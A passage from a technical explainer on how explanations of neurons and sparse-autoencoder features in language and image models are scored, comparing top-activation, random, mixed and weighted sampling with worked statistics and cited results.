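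A neuron can also respond to a different concept at lower activations. In ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng examined neuron 136, which responds to snow and skiing at high activations and to dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Methods that used only the top images described the snow and missed the dogs. They also examined neuron 140, which responds to birds throughout its range, but to different kinds at different strengths. "Snow" would fail as an explanation of neuron 136 once the test used lower activations, but "birds" would be a good explanation of neuron 140 at any level.

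*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) builds a method on this kind of pattern. For each concept, it takes the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of a neuron's activations on examples of that concept, and assigns the concept the range from $\mu-\tau\sigma$ to $\mu+\tau\sigma$, where the researcher chooses $\tau$. The method relies on the finding that a neuron's activations for each concept form a roughly bell-shaped distribution with its own mean. Suppose two equally common concepts have means of 8 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. Nearly all of the stronger half of the examples belong to the first concept. An explanation that names only that concept would pass a test on only the strongest activations but have a coverage of about 50%.

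### Whether weak activations are noise

The main argument for ignoring weak activations is that they may not mean anything. An SAE imperfectly reconstructs the model's internal activity, and some small activations could be by-products of its training. EleutherAI reported that weak activations tend to be less related to the "true" feature, especially in smaller SAEs, and are harder to score. If weak activations are meaningless, a test that includes them unfairly lowers the score of an explanation that does not fit them.

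In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used a test that requires no explanation to check whether weak activations are noise. They showed a person or a language model five short examples and asked which one did not activate the feature. The other four all activated it at strengths within the same tenth of its range. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. If weak activations were pure noise, four weakly activating examples would have nothing in common, and accuracy should be close to 20%.

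The evaluator's accuracy was up to 20% higher on the strongest tenth of examples than on the weakest, but even the weakest had enough in common for it to find the intruder much more often than by chance. For the most interpretable features, accuracy stayed above 75% in the weakest tenths. Human accuracy averaged 65% over 56 features and 78% on the strongest examples. The human evaluators were the researchers, and the features came from SAEs trained on a model with only 135 million parameters, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

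In a second experiment, all five examples activated the feature, but the intruder came from a different tenth. If the feature were simply on or off and had one meaning, strong and weak examples would look alike. Llama 3.1 70B found a weak intruder among very strong examples 51% of the time. It found a strong intruder among weak examples only about 13% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most of these features are not simply on or off, have more than one meaning, or both. They also found no clear evidence of features that simply measure the degree of one property. For such features, the two cases should have been about equally easy. The imbalance may arise because weak examples are more varied, so a strong one among them can look like the most typical of the group.

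The intruder test also helps to interpret a low score in the weaker tenths. A low score can mean that the explanation is too narrow or that the weak activations have no pattern to describe. If an evaluator can still find the intruder among weak examples, the other examples share a pattern that the explanation missed. If the evaluator can't, the problem is more likely to be the feature, and rewriting the explanation will probably not help.

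Some researchers discard activations below a set threshold. In *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), a feature counts only if at least four contexts activate it above the threshold. Raising the threshold leaves fewer features, and the paper describes a trade-off between the number of interpretable features and their quality. Using the same threshold for different networks can also distort comparisons. In this study, a crosscoder kept only about 200 features while another design kept more than 4,000, and the paper cautions that the shared threshold may not measure the crosscoder fairly. A threshold set relative to each unit's own range, such as the upper half of its activating examples, avoids some of this problem.

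### The strongest examples depend on the corpus

The strongest activations also depend on which text the researcher searches. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They searched four collections of text for the sentences that most strongly activated a given neuron. For neuron 221, the sentences from each collection had a clear pattern, but the pattern was different each time. On average, neurons showed 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

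More than 80% of the sets of strongest sentences had a pattern, compared with 14% of randomly chosen sets, so readers were rarely imagining the patterns. Each pattern held within one collection but was a poor guide to the neuron as a whole. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the narrow range of possible English sentences that any common collection covers.

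A top-only test on the same corpus cannot detect this error, even if the explainer and the scorer are given different sentences, because both sets will have the corpus's local pattern. Sampling by tenths may not help either, since a corpus that lacks a certain kind of text lacks it at every activation strength. A better check is to score the same explanation on the fragments that activate the neuron most strongly in a different corpus.

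The dependence on the corpus persists with SAEs, so it is not limited to old models like BERT or to neurons, which often have several meanings. In tests by van der Ben and colleagues, the highest-scoring features changed even between two general collections of web text. Work on images has the same difficulty. *DUNE* (2026), a method for separating the meanings of a unit in a vision model, still starts from the strongest activations, and the paper notes that the choice of image collection defines which concepts the method can find.

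### When a top-only test is enough

A top-only test is enough for a rough label, or for a user who will act only on strong activations. For example, if a monitor raises an alarm only when a feature's activation exceeds 8, its designer should test the explanation on fragments above 8, preferably a random sample, because the very strongest may all be alike. The designer also needs fragments that don't set off the alarm, to measure how often the explanation fits those too.

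The test is also useful as a first filter because it takes little compute. If an explanation doesn't fit the fragments on which the unit is most active, where fitting is easiest, there is little point in running a larger test. Passing is much weaker evidence than failing, since an explanation can pass by being too broad, by describing only one of the unit's meanings, or by describing the corpus rather than the unit.

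How far a good result generalizes depends on how the tester chose the fragments. If ten fragments drawn at random from the strongest tenth all fit the explanation, the tester can be 95% confident that it fits at least 74% of that tenth, assuming the rater makes no mistakes. If the ten are the ten strongest, the result is exact for those ten but sets no such limit for any others. A sound claim would be that the explanation fits 18 of the 20 strongest fragments in a named corpus where the unit is active on 4,000 fragments. The broader claim that the unit responds to fruit also requires tests on weaker activations and on text where the unit is inactive.

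## Scoring on randomly drawn text

A random-only test uses fragments drawn from ordinary text without regard to the unit's activity. If the sample is large enough, strong activations, weak ones, near-misses and irrelevant text all appear about as often as they do in the corpus. The score then measures how well the explanation predicts the unit's activity in normal use, and the tester doesn't have to decide how much each kind of fragment should count. *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (Bai and Ma, 2024) summarises OpenAI's case for random-only scoring, which is that the score reflects how well an explanation captures the neuron's behaviour across the model's training text.

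Oikarinen and colleagues provide evidence for this standard. They took units with known descriptions and changed the record of which inputs fit each description. Removing half of the fitting inputs at random made a description too narrow, and adding an equal number of wrong ones made it too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both cases. On uniformly drawn data, the correlation fell for more than 99% of units in both tests. When half of the inputs were chosen because they strongly activated the unit, it fell for only 60% of the units whose descriptions had become too broad. This mixed test used only 50 inputs, which may explain part of the difference.

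### How much text a rare feature needs

If a feature is active in one fragment in 1,000, ten random fragments have about a 1% chance of including an active one. A tester who wants ten active fragments needs to draw 10,000 random ones on average, and about 15,700 for a 95% chance of getting at least ten.

| Share of fragments with activity | Chance of any activity in ten random fragments | Fragments for a 95% chance of any activity | Fragments for ten active ones, on average |
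|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 65% | 29 | 100 |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 300 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 30,000 | 100,000 |

Many real features are in the lower rows. In the 131,000-feature SAE that Paulo and colleagues tested, 30% of the features in an average layer were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens. Each of these features has at most a 1.3% chance of being active anywhere in a random sample of 640 tokens. Even with 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens, van der Ben and colleagues had to sample 2,000 features of one 8-billion-parameter model to get about 250 active ones.

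If a feature is never active in the sample, the correlation is undefined, even if the sample has exposed serious errors in the explanation. The earlier "stop" feature is active in one fragment in 10,000, and another nine in every 10,000 contain "stop" without "don't" or "won't". A random sample of 10,000 fragments has a 37% chance of containing none where the feature is active. The explanation "the word stop" will still have wrongly matched about nine fragments, which is good evidence that it is too broad. The counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives are therefore worth reporting alongside the correlation.

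Researchers who average scores over many features must also decide how to handle undefined scores. If they count these as zero, a flawless explanation of the "stop" feature would average 0.001 on tests of ten random fragments, because only one test in 1,000 contains activity. If they leave undefined scores out, or redraw until the sample contains activity, the average is too high instead. Nearly all the remaining tests have one active fragment and nine irrelevant ones, so "the word stop" scores 1.00 about 99% of the time, although its correlation over all text is 0.32.

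Even ten active fragments give only a rough estimate. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive limits on the sampling error of several measures. For coverage, which they call precision because they treat the unit as a detector, the limit depends on the number of active examples $n$ and not on the size of the whole sample. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is no more than

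$$
\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.
$$

With ten active fragments, the limit on the error in estimated coverage is 0.43 at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 185 active fragments, which means drawing about 185,000 random fragments if the feature is active in one in 1,000. This limit is cautious because it holds whatever the true coverage is. An ordinary 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.1 needs at most about 96 active fragments.

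Some measures converge on smaller samples but are less informative. Yan and colleagues simulated a concept present in one input in 1,000 and found that plain accuracy converged fastest as the sample grew. But the simulated unit was inactive on 95% of inputs, so an explanation that matched no inputs would have been 95% accurate.

### Two meanings of "random"

A tester can avoid empty samples by drawing only from fragments on which the unit's activity varies. Papers often call this sample random too, although it is very different from a random sample of all text. An SAE feature's activity varies within a fragment only if the feature is active on some tokens, so for SAE features these fragments are random activating examples.

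This sample can measure coverage, because it includes weak and strong activations in their natural proportions. However, like a top-only test, it does little to test specificity, because it excludes all silent fragments. The explanation "the word stop" therefore can't lose points for the 900 fragments per million that contain "stop" but do not activate the feature.

It is not always clear from a paper which sample it used. Paulo and colleagues describe the usual practice as mixing the strongest contexts with others drawn at random from "the activating corpus". Bai and Ma list "randomly activated" excerpts among their settings, but elsewhere say that the tokens are drawn uniformly at random from the validation text. If a paper reports in how many of its random fragments the unit was active, readers can compare that share with the unit's base rate. For example, a feature that is active in one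 fragment in 1,000 should almost never be active in all of five random fragments.

The distinction hardly matters for a neuron that is active on a fifth of all tokens, since its activity varies in nearly every fragment. It becomes very important when a study compares such neurons with SAE features, because the same sampling rule then tests the two groups differently.

### A random-only test of SAE features

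Cunningham and colleagues made such a comparison in 2023, using two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They took a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and recorded each feature's activity. They skipped any feature whose activity varied in fewer than 20 fragments, or about one in 2,500, so the results leave out the rarest features.

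The 640-token test set consisted of five strong fragments and five random ones. The random ones were drawn only from fragments with "non-zero variation" in the feature's activation. A feature that barely passed the cut-off had just 20 such fragments, so its random and strongest fragments came from the same 20.

Cunningham and colleagues considered random fragments preferable in principle, given a large enough sample. They used a mixture of strong and random fragments because 640 random tokens would probably contain strong activations for only the most common features. But activations are usually large in the strong fragments and small in the random ones, which could make the active tokens too easy to identify. They therefore repeated the scoring with random fragments only. They describe changing only this step, so the requirement of non-zero variation probably still applied.

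Scores on random fragments alone were significantly lower than scores on a mix of top and random fragments, as OpenAI had also found for neurons. The SAE features still consistently outscored the baselines (the model's own coordinates, random directions, and directions found by principal component analysis and independent component analysis), especially in the early layers. Their advantage therefore did not depend on including the fragments with the strongest activations.

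The size of that advantage is harder to interpret. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the repeat probably understates it, because SAE features are active on fewer tokens of a given fragment than the baselines are. But if the repeat still required non-zero variation in each fragment, that requirement would have favoured the features. It would have removed the fragments where a feature is inactive, on which its explanation could fail, while excluding little text for directions that are active much more often.

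### Do small samples underestimate the score?

Cunningham and colleagues attribute the lower scores partly to heavy-tailed activity, meaning that a few very large activations account for much of a feature's variation. They expect a small random sample to underestimate the true correlation because it usually misses these activations.

Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000 and an activation of 1 on one token in 100. The simulator predicts the strong activations exactly but misses all the weak ones. It also occasionally predicts a faint activation on a token where the feature is inactive. Over all text, the correlation between predicted and actual activations is about 0.71. A random sample of 640 tokens has a 6% chance of containing a strong activation. The score is about 0.97 if the sample contains one and close to 0 if it contains none. The mean score over many samples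 is about 0.06, so small samples underestimate the correlation on average, although they occasionally overestimate it greatly.

The score falls because the explanation fits strong activations better than weak ones, and the small sample contains mostly weak ones. Heavy tails alone wouldn't lower the score, since a simulator that predicted every activation exactly would score 1 on any sample with activity. The low score is a poor estimate of the correlation over all text, but it correctly shows that the explanation fails on weak activations. Cunningham and colleagues describe the random-only score as a measure of how well an explanation of the strongest examples accounts for the whole range of activity.

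The most direct way to distinguish underestimation from a bad explanation is to enlarge the sample. In the example, a sample of 64,000 tokens has a 99.8% chance of including a strong activation, and the score approaches 0.71 as the sample grows further. The score of an explanation that also fails on strong activations would stay low. If a larger sample is impractical, the tester can look at the errors in the small one. Missed weak activations are compatible with underestimation, since strong activations outside the sample could outweigh them. Frequent predictions of activity on text where the neuron is inactive are a worse sign, because these errors would increase in proportion to the sample size.

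Atkinson and Feucht list two reasons why random-only scoring was difficult for OpenAI's neurons: many neurons are rarely active, and a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation. Both reasons need checking, and a larger sample helps only with the first. If a neuron is active on a fifth of all tokens, five random fragments of 64 tokens contain about 64 active tokens, so a low score can't be due to a lack of activity, though it could still be due to a lack of strong activity. OpenAI's ablation scoring gave similarly poor results on random text, with most explanations scoring very close to 0, according to Oikarinen and Weng.

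Bai and Ma used both kinds of test on GPT-2-style models and on CRATE, a language model designed to have sparse activity. Their random-only test used five 64-token excerpts and their top-and-random test used ten. The table gives the average correlation across layers:

| Layers in the model | CRATE, top-and-random | CRATE, random-only | GPT-2, top-and-random | GPT-2, random-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
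| 1 | 0.039 | 0.048 | 0.088 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 0.081 | 0.070 | 0.042 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.036 | 0.014 |
| 6 | 0.080 | 0.064 | 0.054 | 0.031 |
| 12 | 0.068 | 0.051 | 0.063 | 0.027 |

Scores on randomly drawn text alone were lower in eight of the ten cases and slightly higher for the two one-layer models. All the scores were low, perhaps partly because the simulator was Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023.

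In the 12-layer models, CRATE's lead over GPT-2 was 0.005 on the top-and-random test and 0.024 on the random-only test. Bai and Ma take the larger gap as evidence that CRATE's neurons are better at not activating on irrelevant text. But they report that the activations they scored were denser in CRATE than in GPT-2, so random excerpts would have activated CRATE's neurons more often. By the heavy-tail argument, this difference could account for some of the gap.

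Their results for SAE features are similar. In the one-layer GPT-2 model, neurons averaged 0.089 on the random-only test and SAE features averaged 0.029. On another test, which used eight-token excerpts and included many from across the activation range, the SAE features scored higher than the neurons of both models. Bai and Ma attribute the features' low scores on the longer excerpts to the features being inactive nearly 99% of the time.

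### When random-only scoring is workable

Random-only scoring works best for units that are active often. If a neuron is active in one fragment in ten, 100 random fragments will contain about ten active ones. Features of smaller SAEs tend to be active more often. Paulo and colleagues found that about 10% of the features in an SAE with 16,000 features were active fewer than 200 times in 10 million tokens, compared with 30% in one with 131,000. For the larger SAE, the share fell to 15% on text closer to the model's training data, so the choice of corpus also affects how large the sample must be.

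For rarer features, the main obstacle is the cost of the scorer. One run of the language model records the activity of every unit, but the scorer must reread the sample for each explanation. At the prices Paulo and colleagues estimated, testing one explanation on 10,000 fragments would cost about $0.59 with detection and $3.60 with all-at-once simulation. That is affordable for a few hundred features, but 100,000 features would cost about $59,000 and $360,000, respectively. The embedding test uses a much smaller model, with 400 million parameters, and could cover more text. If the explanation is as simple as "the word stop", a word search can check the whole corpus at almost no cost.

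If a feature activates on one fragment in 1,000, a scorer that wrongly accepts even one in 1,000 of the other fragments will produce about as many false alarms as there are true activations, even in a large sample.

Most researchers therefore still add activating examples deliberately. Even Chen, who in 2026 built new test fragments to remove clues about where the activity was, used five activating and five random fragments per feature. A tester who adds activating fragments can weight the results to restore the natural proportions. A tester who uses only random fragments should report how many were activating along with the score, since 10,000 random fragments might contain 1,000 activating ones for one unit and none for another.

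## Mixing strong and random examples

Top-and-random scoring became the usual test because it takes few fragments to avoid samples in which the unit is never active. Five of the unit's strongest fragments guarantee some activity, and five random ones usually add text on which it is inactive. For a feature that is active in one fragment in 1,000, a tester drawing only at random would need about 5,000 fragments to get five active ones. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Anthropic's SAE studies of 2023 and 2024 also used this mixture, but with a rank correlation, which compares the order of the values and ignores their size.

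The mixture also makes scores more repeatable, since only the random half of the examples changes each time. But a repeatable score can still be a poor estimate of how well the explanation works on ordinary text.

### What the mixture estimates

Suppose a unit is active on 500 of a corpus's 50,000 fragments, and a test uses the five strongest fragments plus five random ones. The five strongest are 0.01% of the corpus but half of the test. The other 495 active fragments can enter only through the random half, and only about 5% of tests include any of them. The remaining 95% or so contain only the five strongest fragments and fragments on which the unit is inactive.

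The altered proportions would matter even if all activations were equally strong. Let $b$ be the share of test fragments on which the unit is active, $C$ the explanation's coverage, and $f$ the share of silent fragments that it wrongly fits. The explanation then fits a share $q=bC+(1-b)f$ of the whole test, and for an on-or-off unit the correlation is

$$
r=(C-f)\sqrt{\frac{b(1-b)}{q(1-q)}}.
$$

Suppose an explanation has a coverage of 0.9 and wrongly fits 1% of silent fragments. Its correlation is 0.89 if the unit is active on half of the test, but 0.27 if the unit is active on only 0.1% of it, as it might be in ordinary text, even though the error rates are the same. In a real top-and-random test, the coverage $C$ would also change, because it would include only the strongest activations.

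### Telling fragments apart and telling tokens apart

A simulator can raise its score on a mixed test by predicting more activity in the strong fragments than in the random ones, or by picking out the right tokens within a fragment. Chen gives a formula that separates these two effects.

Write $a_{st}$ for the recorded activation at token $t$ of fragment $s$ and $p_{st}$ for the predicted one. Fragment $s$ has the average activation $\bar a_s$ and the average prediction $\bar p_s$, and $\bar a$ is the average activation over all tokens. Let $V$ be the sum of the squared differences between each activation and $\bar a$, and let $W$ be the same sum with each activation compared with its own fragment's average $\bar a_s$ instead. The quantity

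$$
\eta_a=\sqrt{1-\frac{W}{V}}
$$

measures how much of the variation in activity lies between fragments. It is 0 if all fragments have the same average and 1 if the activation never varies within a fragment. The same formula applied to the predictions gives $\eta_p$. Next, let $r_w$ be the correlation between $a_{st}-\bar a_s$ and $p_{st}-\bar p_s$ over all tokens, which compares each token only with others in its own fragment. Let $r_b$ be the correlation between the fragment averages $\bar a_s$ and $\bar p_s$, with each fragment counted in proportion to its length. Then

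$$
r=r_w\sqrt{1-\eta_a^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_p^2}+r_b\,\eta_a\,\eta_p .
$$

The first term is the part of the score that comes from telling tokens apart within fragments, and the second is the part that comes from telling fragments apart. Neither $r_b$ nor $\eta_p$ can exceed 1, so the second term can't exceed $\eta_a$. If a simulator predicts the same value for every token in a fragment, the first term is zero. Its best possible score is then $\eta_a$, which it reaches by predicting each fragment's true average.

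For example, suppose a unit has activations 0, 0, 0 and 8 on the fragment "she bought ripe cherries", and 0 on every token of a second four-token fragment. Then $\eta_a$ is 0.38, so a simulator that recognises that the first fragment is about fruit, but predicts the same activation for all four of its words, scores 0.38.

How much credit an explanation can get for telling fragments apart depends on how densely the unit is active. If half of the fragments are active, at equal strength, on a share $k$ of their tokens, and the other half are silent, then $\eta_a=\sqrt{k/(2-k)}$. A neuron that is active on a fifth of the tokens in its strong fragments has an $\eta_a$ of 0.33. For a feature that is active on one token in 64, $\eta_a$ is 0.09, so nearly all of a high score must come from finding the right token. The same mixture can therefore test different skills for neurons and for SAE features.

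Chen applied the formula to the top-and-random test sets of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from OpenAI's 2023 release. Two simple rules that ignore both the explanation and the text scored higher on average than GPT-4's simulator:

| Prediction | Information used | Mean correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Each fragment's true average activation | The recorded activations | 0.288 |
| 1 on the five top fragments, 0 on the others | Which five fragments are the strongest | 0.227 |
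| GPT-4's simulated activations | The explanation and the text | 0.160 |

The second rule works because the release lists each neuron's five strongest fragments first. It scored higher than GPT-4 on 287 of the 400 neurons, although Chen devised it after seeing the data. The result shows that a method can score 0.2 or 0.3 on such a test without any ability to find the right token. It is not evidence that GPT-4 exploited the order of the fragments or their true activations, because GPT-4 had access to neither.

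Telling fragments apart is partly a legitimate success. If a neuron is active throughout legal documents, the explanation "legal documents" should lead a simulator to predict more activity in a contract than in a recipe. Chen accepts this and objects only that a single pooled score hides how much of it comes from such differences. Reporting $r_w$ alongside the score addresses this. For GPT-4 on these neurons, $r_w$ averaged 0.143 and $r_b$ 0.270, so its predictions matched the differences between fragments better than those within them.

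The split can also change how one reads a comparison between simulators. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text, averaged 0.197 on the same neurons. It led GPT-4 by 0.037, and 0.027 of that lead came from telling fragments apart. On 49 SAE features of GPT-2 Small, tested on a mixture of activating and random fragments, most of Jev's score (0.285 of 0.331) came instead from telling tokens apart. This fits the calculation above, since SAE features tend to be active on fewer tokens.

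This doubt applies less to high scores. If $\eta_a$ is 0.29 for some neuron and the score is 0.8, at least 0.51 of the score must come from within fragments. But a simulator may find the right tokens even when the explanation is too broad.

### Two tests of the score itself

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring measures with their two checks for descriptions that are too narrow or too broad. The missing-labels test removes half of the labels marking inputs as fitting a description, which halves the coverage of a perfect description. The extra-labels test adds as many wrong labels as there are correct ones, which halves the precision of a perfect description.

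A measure succeeds on a unit if its score falls by more than 0.001 after the change, with every measure rescaled to run from 0 to 1. To pass, it must succeed on more than 90% of units in both tests. Oikarinen and colleagues required this for real units, from several image models and two sizes of GPT-2, and for simulated units that match a concept perfectly. The results for real units include these:

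| Measure | Score fell with missing labels | Score fell with extra labels | Passes overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation, all inputs or a uniform sample | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 score | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |
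| Rank correlation, top-and-random | 80.0% | 59.8% | no |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | no |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Coverage alone | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision alone | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |

The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and coverage. Intersection over union is the share of inputs that both activate the unit and fit the description, out of all inputs that do either. AUPRC summarises how precision changes as the scorer accepts more inputs. Of the 18 measures, only these five clearly passed. Passing is a minimum requirement, and cosine similarity has a separate flaw: adding a constant to all of a unit's activations can ruin the score.

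Balanced accuracy and AUC, the usual measures for detection and fuzzing, fail the extra-labels test, so replacing simulation with detection doesn't solve the problem of broad explanations. Rank correlation fails both tests even on uniformly drawn inputs, because most inputs neither activate the unit nor fit the description, and these inputs largely determine the ranks.

The simulated units show why the top-and-random correlation fails. Each test used 25 inputs from the strongest 0.2% and 25 random ones. The table gives the results of the extra-labels test at different base rates:

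| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Average fall, uniform sampling | Average fall, top-and-random | Top-and-random tests in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.9% | 0.48 | 0.49 | 100% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.03 | 93% |
| 1% | 0.15 | 0.003 | 23% |
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 0.0002 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 0.15 | 0.0000 | 0.1% |

On the usual scale for correlations, which is twice as wide, a fall of 0.15 is a drop from 1.00 to about 0.71, the square root of precision times coverage when precision is 0.5 and coverage is full. Top-and-random scoring usually misses this drop because the sample usually contains no wrongly labeled inputs. If a unit is active on 1% of inputs, the wrong labels cover another 1%, and 25 random inputs include at least one of them 22% of the time, which is almost exactly the share of tests in which the score fell.

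A larger sample with the same proportions would include some wrong labels, but they would barely lower the score. For a unit that is active on 0.1% of inputs, the description with doubled labels would score 0.999 on an unlimited sample of half strong and half random inputs, but 0.71 on ordinary inputs. The failure therefore comes mainly from the mixture, though the small sample also makes the error hard to notice.

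The results for GPT-2 are similar. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the output units that predict the 500 most common tokens, in both GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 XL. Extra labels lowered the correlation for every unit on the full text, but for only 48% and 51% of units on the top-and-random test, which is about what we would expect if the score moved up or down by chance.

Real explanations may not fail at random, since a description that is too broad usually goes wrong on related inputs, as "the word stop" does. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test on an image classifier, replacing each class with the next broader category in a standard dictionary of word meanings. The top-and-random correlation did better than in the earlier test, falling for 70% of units instead of 47%, but it still failed. The correlation over all images fell for 99.6% of units.

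### Whether mixing keeps explanations in the right order

One argument for the mixture is that users often need only a ranking. If the mixture raises all scores by a similar amount, the best explanation still comes first, and the tester avoids the large sampling error of a small random test. Some evidence supports this. Cunningham and colleagues' SAE features still scored higher than the baselines on random fragments alone. In Bai and Ma's comparison of CRATE and GPT-2, the same model scored higher on both kinds of test at all five sizes. Chen found that score levels on public test sets reveal little about the explanations, but did not show that published rankings are wrong.

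In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested the ordering of explanations more directly. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate description and measured how consistently the correct pairs scored above the incorrect ones. Their measure, AUPRC, is 1 if every correct pair scores higher than every incorrect pair. For the 1,000 output units of an image classifier, with class names as the descriptions, correlation over all images had an AUPRC of 0.9998 and top-and-random correlation had an AUPRC of 0.9993.

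They then added 400 broader categories, with a unit for each. The candidate descriptions for a unit now included some that were right about the subject but too broad or too narrow. The correlation over all images fell to 0.94, and the top-and-random correlation fell to 0.44. The top-and-random test used only 50 images, but it also used 50 in the first comparison, where the correlation was nearly perfect.

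The mixture therefore seems good at ranking unrelated descriptions, such as "fruit" and "court cases", but poor at ranking descriptions of different breadth, such as "fruit" and "cherries". This weakness could distort a comparison of two explainers if one tends to write broader explanations.

### Weighting the sample back to ordinary text

Oikarinen and colleagues note that a tester can include extra strong examples and still pass the extra-labels test by correcting for the way they were sampled. The correction gives each fragment a weight equal to its group's share of the corpus divided by its share of the test. If strong fragments are 0.1% of the corpus and half of the test, each gets a weight of $0.001/0.5=0.002$. The remaining fragments get $0.999/0.5=1.998$. With weights $w_i$, the correlation becomes

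$$
r=\frac{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a)(p_i-\bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i w_i(p_i-\bar p)^2}},
\qquad
\bar a=\frac{\sum_i w_i a_i}{\sum_i w_i},
$$

where $\bar p$ is the weighted average of the predictions. In a simulation test, every token takes the weight of its fragment.

Suppose the 0.1% are all the fragments on which an on-or-off unit is active. The tester draws 50 of them at random and 50 of the silent ones, and the explanation fits 45 of the first group and one of the second:

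| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted | 45 | 5 | 1 | 49 | 0.88 |
| Weighted | 0.09 | 0.01 | 1.998 | 97.902 | 0.19 |

The weighted figure estimates the correlation on ordinary text, but it depends almost entirely on one silent fragment. If the tester had drawn no false positives, the weighted correlation would have been 0.95. An explanation that wrongly fits 2% of silent text has a 36% chance of producing no false positives among 50 silent fragments. Weighting therefore corrects the proportions, but it also shows that a small random half provides little evidence about specificity.

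The correction also requires every fragment to have a known chance of being in the test. If a tester always takes the five strongest of 1,000 active fragments, those five can't represent the other 995. A tester can treat the strongest fragments as a separate group and draw the random half from everything else, but fragments from the middle of the activation range are then as rare in the random half as before. If a unit is active on 1% of fragments and the strong group is the top 0.1% of all fragments, 50 random fragments will include at least one of the other active fragments only about a third of the time.

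A better method is to make a separate group for each kind of fragment that could change the result. The earlier "stop" corpus has 100 fragments on which the feature is active, 900 silent ones that contain "stop", and 999,000 others. A tester could draw 20 from each group and weight each fragment by the number it represents in the corpus, which is 5, 45 or 49,950. The broad explanation, "the word stop", then scores 0.32, the same as on the whole corpus. The narrow one, "stop after don't", scores 0.77 if it fits the expected 12 of the 20 active fragments. With these 60 judgements, the narrow explanation ranks higher, as on the whole corpus, whereas it ranked lower with ten strong and ten random fragments.

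The large weights make this test sensitive to mistakes by the scorer. If the scorer wrongly accepts one of the 20 unrelated fragments, the estimate gains 49,950 false positives and the broad explanation's score falls from 0.32 to 0.04. When a word search or another reliable rule can show that the explanation doesn't fit the unrelated text, the tester should use that rule there instead of a language model's judgement.

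### Using an inexpensive model to choose the examples

A word search can find silent fragments that contain "stop", but most explanations are harder to match. *Beyond Top Activations*, published at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, describes a way to score explanations of units in image models without having people rate every image. An inexpensive model first estimates which images fit the explanation, and the tester uses these estimates to choose which images to show to human raters.

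An earlier preprint of the same work, by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, sets out the mathematics. Let $c_i$ be 1 if image $i$ fits the explanation and 0 if it does not. If the averages and spreads are already known, the estimate of the correlation varies least when the chance of drawing an image is proportional to

$$
|(a_i-\bar a)(c_i-\bar c)|.
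$$

This rule, a form of importance sampling, is more likely to pick images that strongly activate the unit and fit the explanation, because they contribute most to the correlation. Since $c_i$ is unknown until people have rated the image, the tester uses an estimate from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A small added constant gives every image some chance of being drawn. After people rate the drawn images, the tester estimates the average and spread of $c$ and then the correlation, weighting the images at each step to correct for the uneven sampling.

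The published study reports that this method needs about 13 times fewer images than uniform sampling for the same accuracy. The preprint reported about 30 times fewer. A statistical method for combining several people's answers also cuts the number of ratings per image by a factor of about three. Together, the two methods reduce the total cost by a factor of about 40. The preprint estimates that having three people rate every image would cost about $600 per explanation, while its own test, with 90 images and two raters per image, cost $0.72.

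The benefit of using SigLIP to guide sampling depends on how well it recognises the concept. For units whose concept SigLIP recognised almost perfectly, 180 images gave an average error of 9% of the true correlation, compared with 68% for uniform sampling. When SigLIP did little better than chance, both methods had an error of about 27%. In the preprint, sampling in proportion to the square of the activation, which needs no second model, was less accurate than using SigLIP but still much more accurate than uniform sampling.

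Neither version tested the method on text. An image model's unit can have one activation per image, but simulation needs a prediction for every token, and tokens from the same fragment are not independent. Many SAE features are also much rarer than the classes in ImageNet, the image collection used in the study, where each class covers about one image in 1,000. A text version would need its own guide that takes little compute, perhaps an embedding model like the one Paulo and colleagues used for scoring.

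The sampling rule may also need changing for rare features. It is optimal only when the average and spread of $c$ are known, but a tester has to estimate both from the sample. Suppose an on-or-off feature is active on 0.1% of fragments, and a broad explanation fits all of those plus another 0.9% of fragments. Even with a perfect guide, about 98% of the fragments drawn would both fit the explanation and activate the feature. Fewer than 1% would be false positives, and a sample of 90 would contain no false positives about 45% of the time. In those samples the broad explanation would look nearly perfect. A tester working with text would therefore need to reserve part of the sample for fragments that seem to fit the explanation but don't activate the feature.

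## Choosing the examples on which the unit is silent

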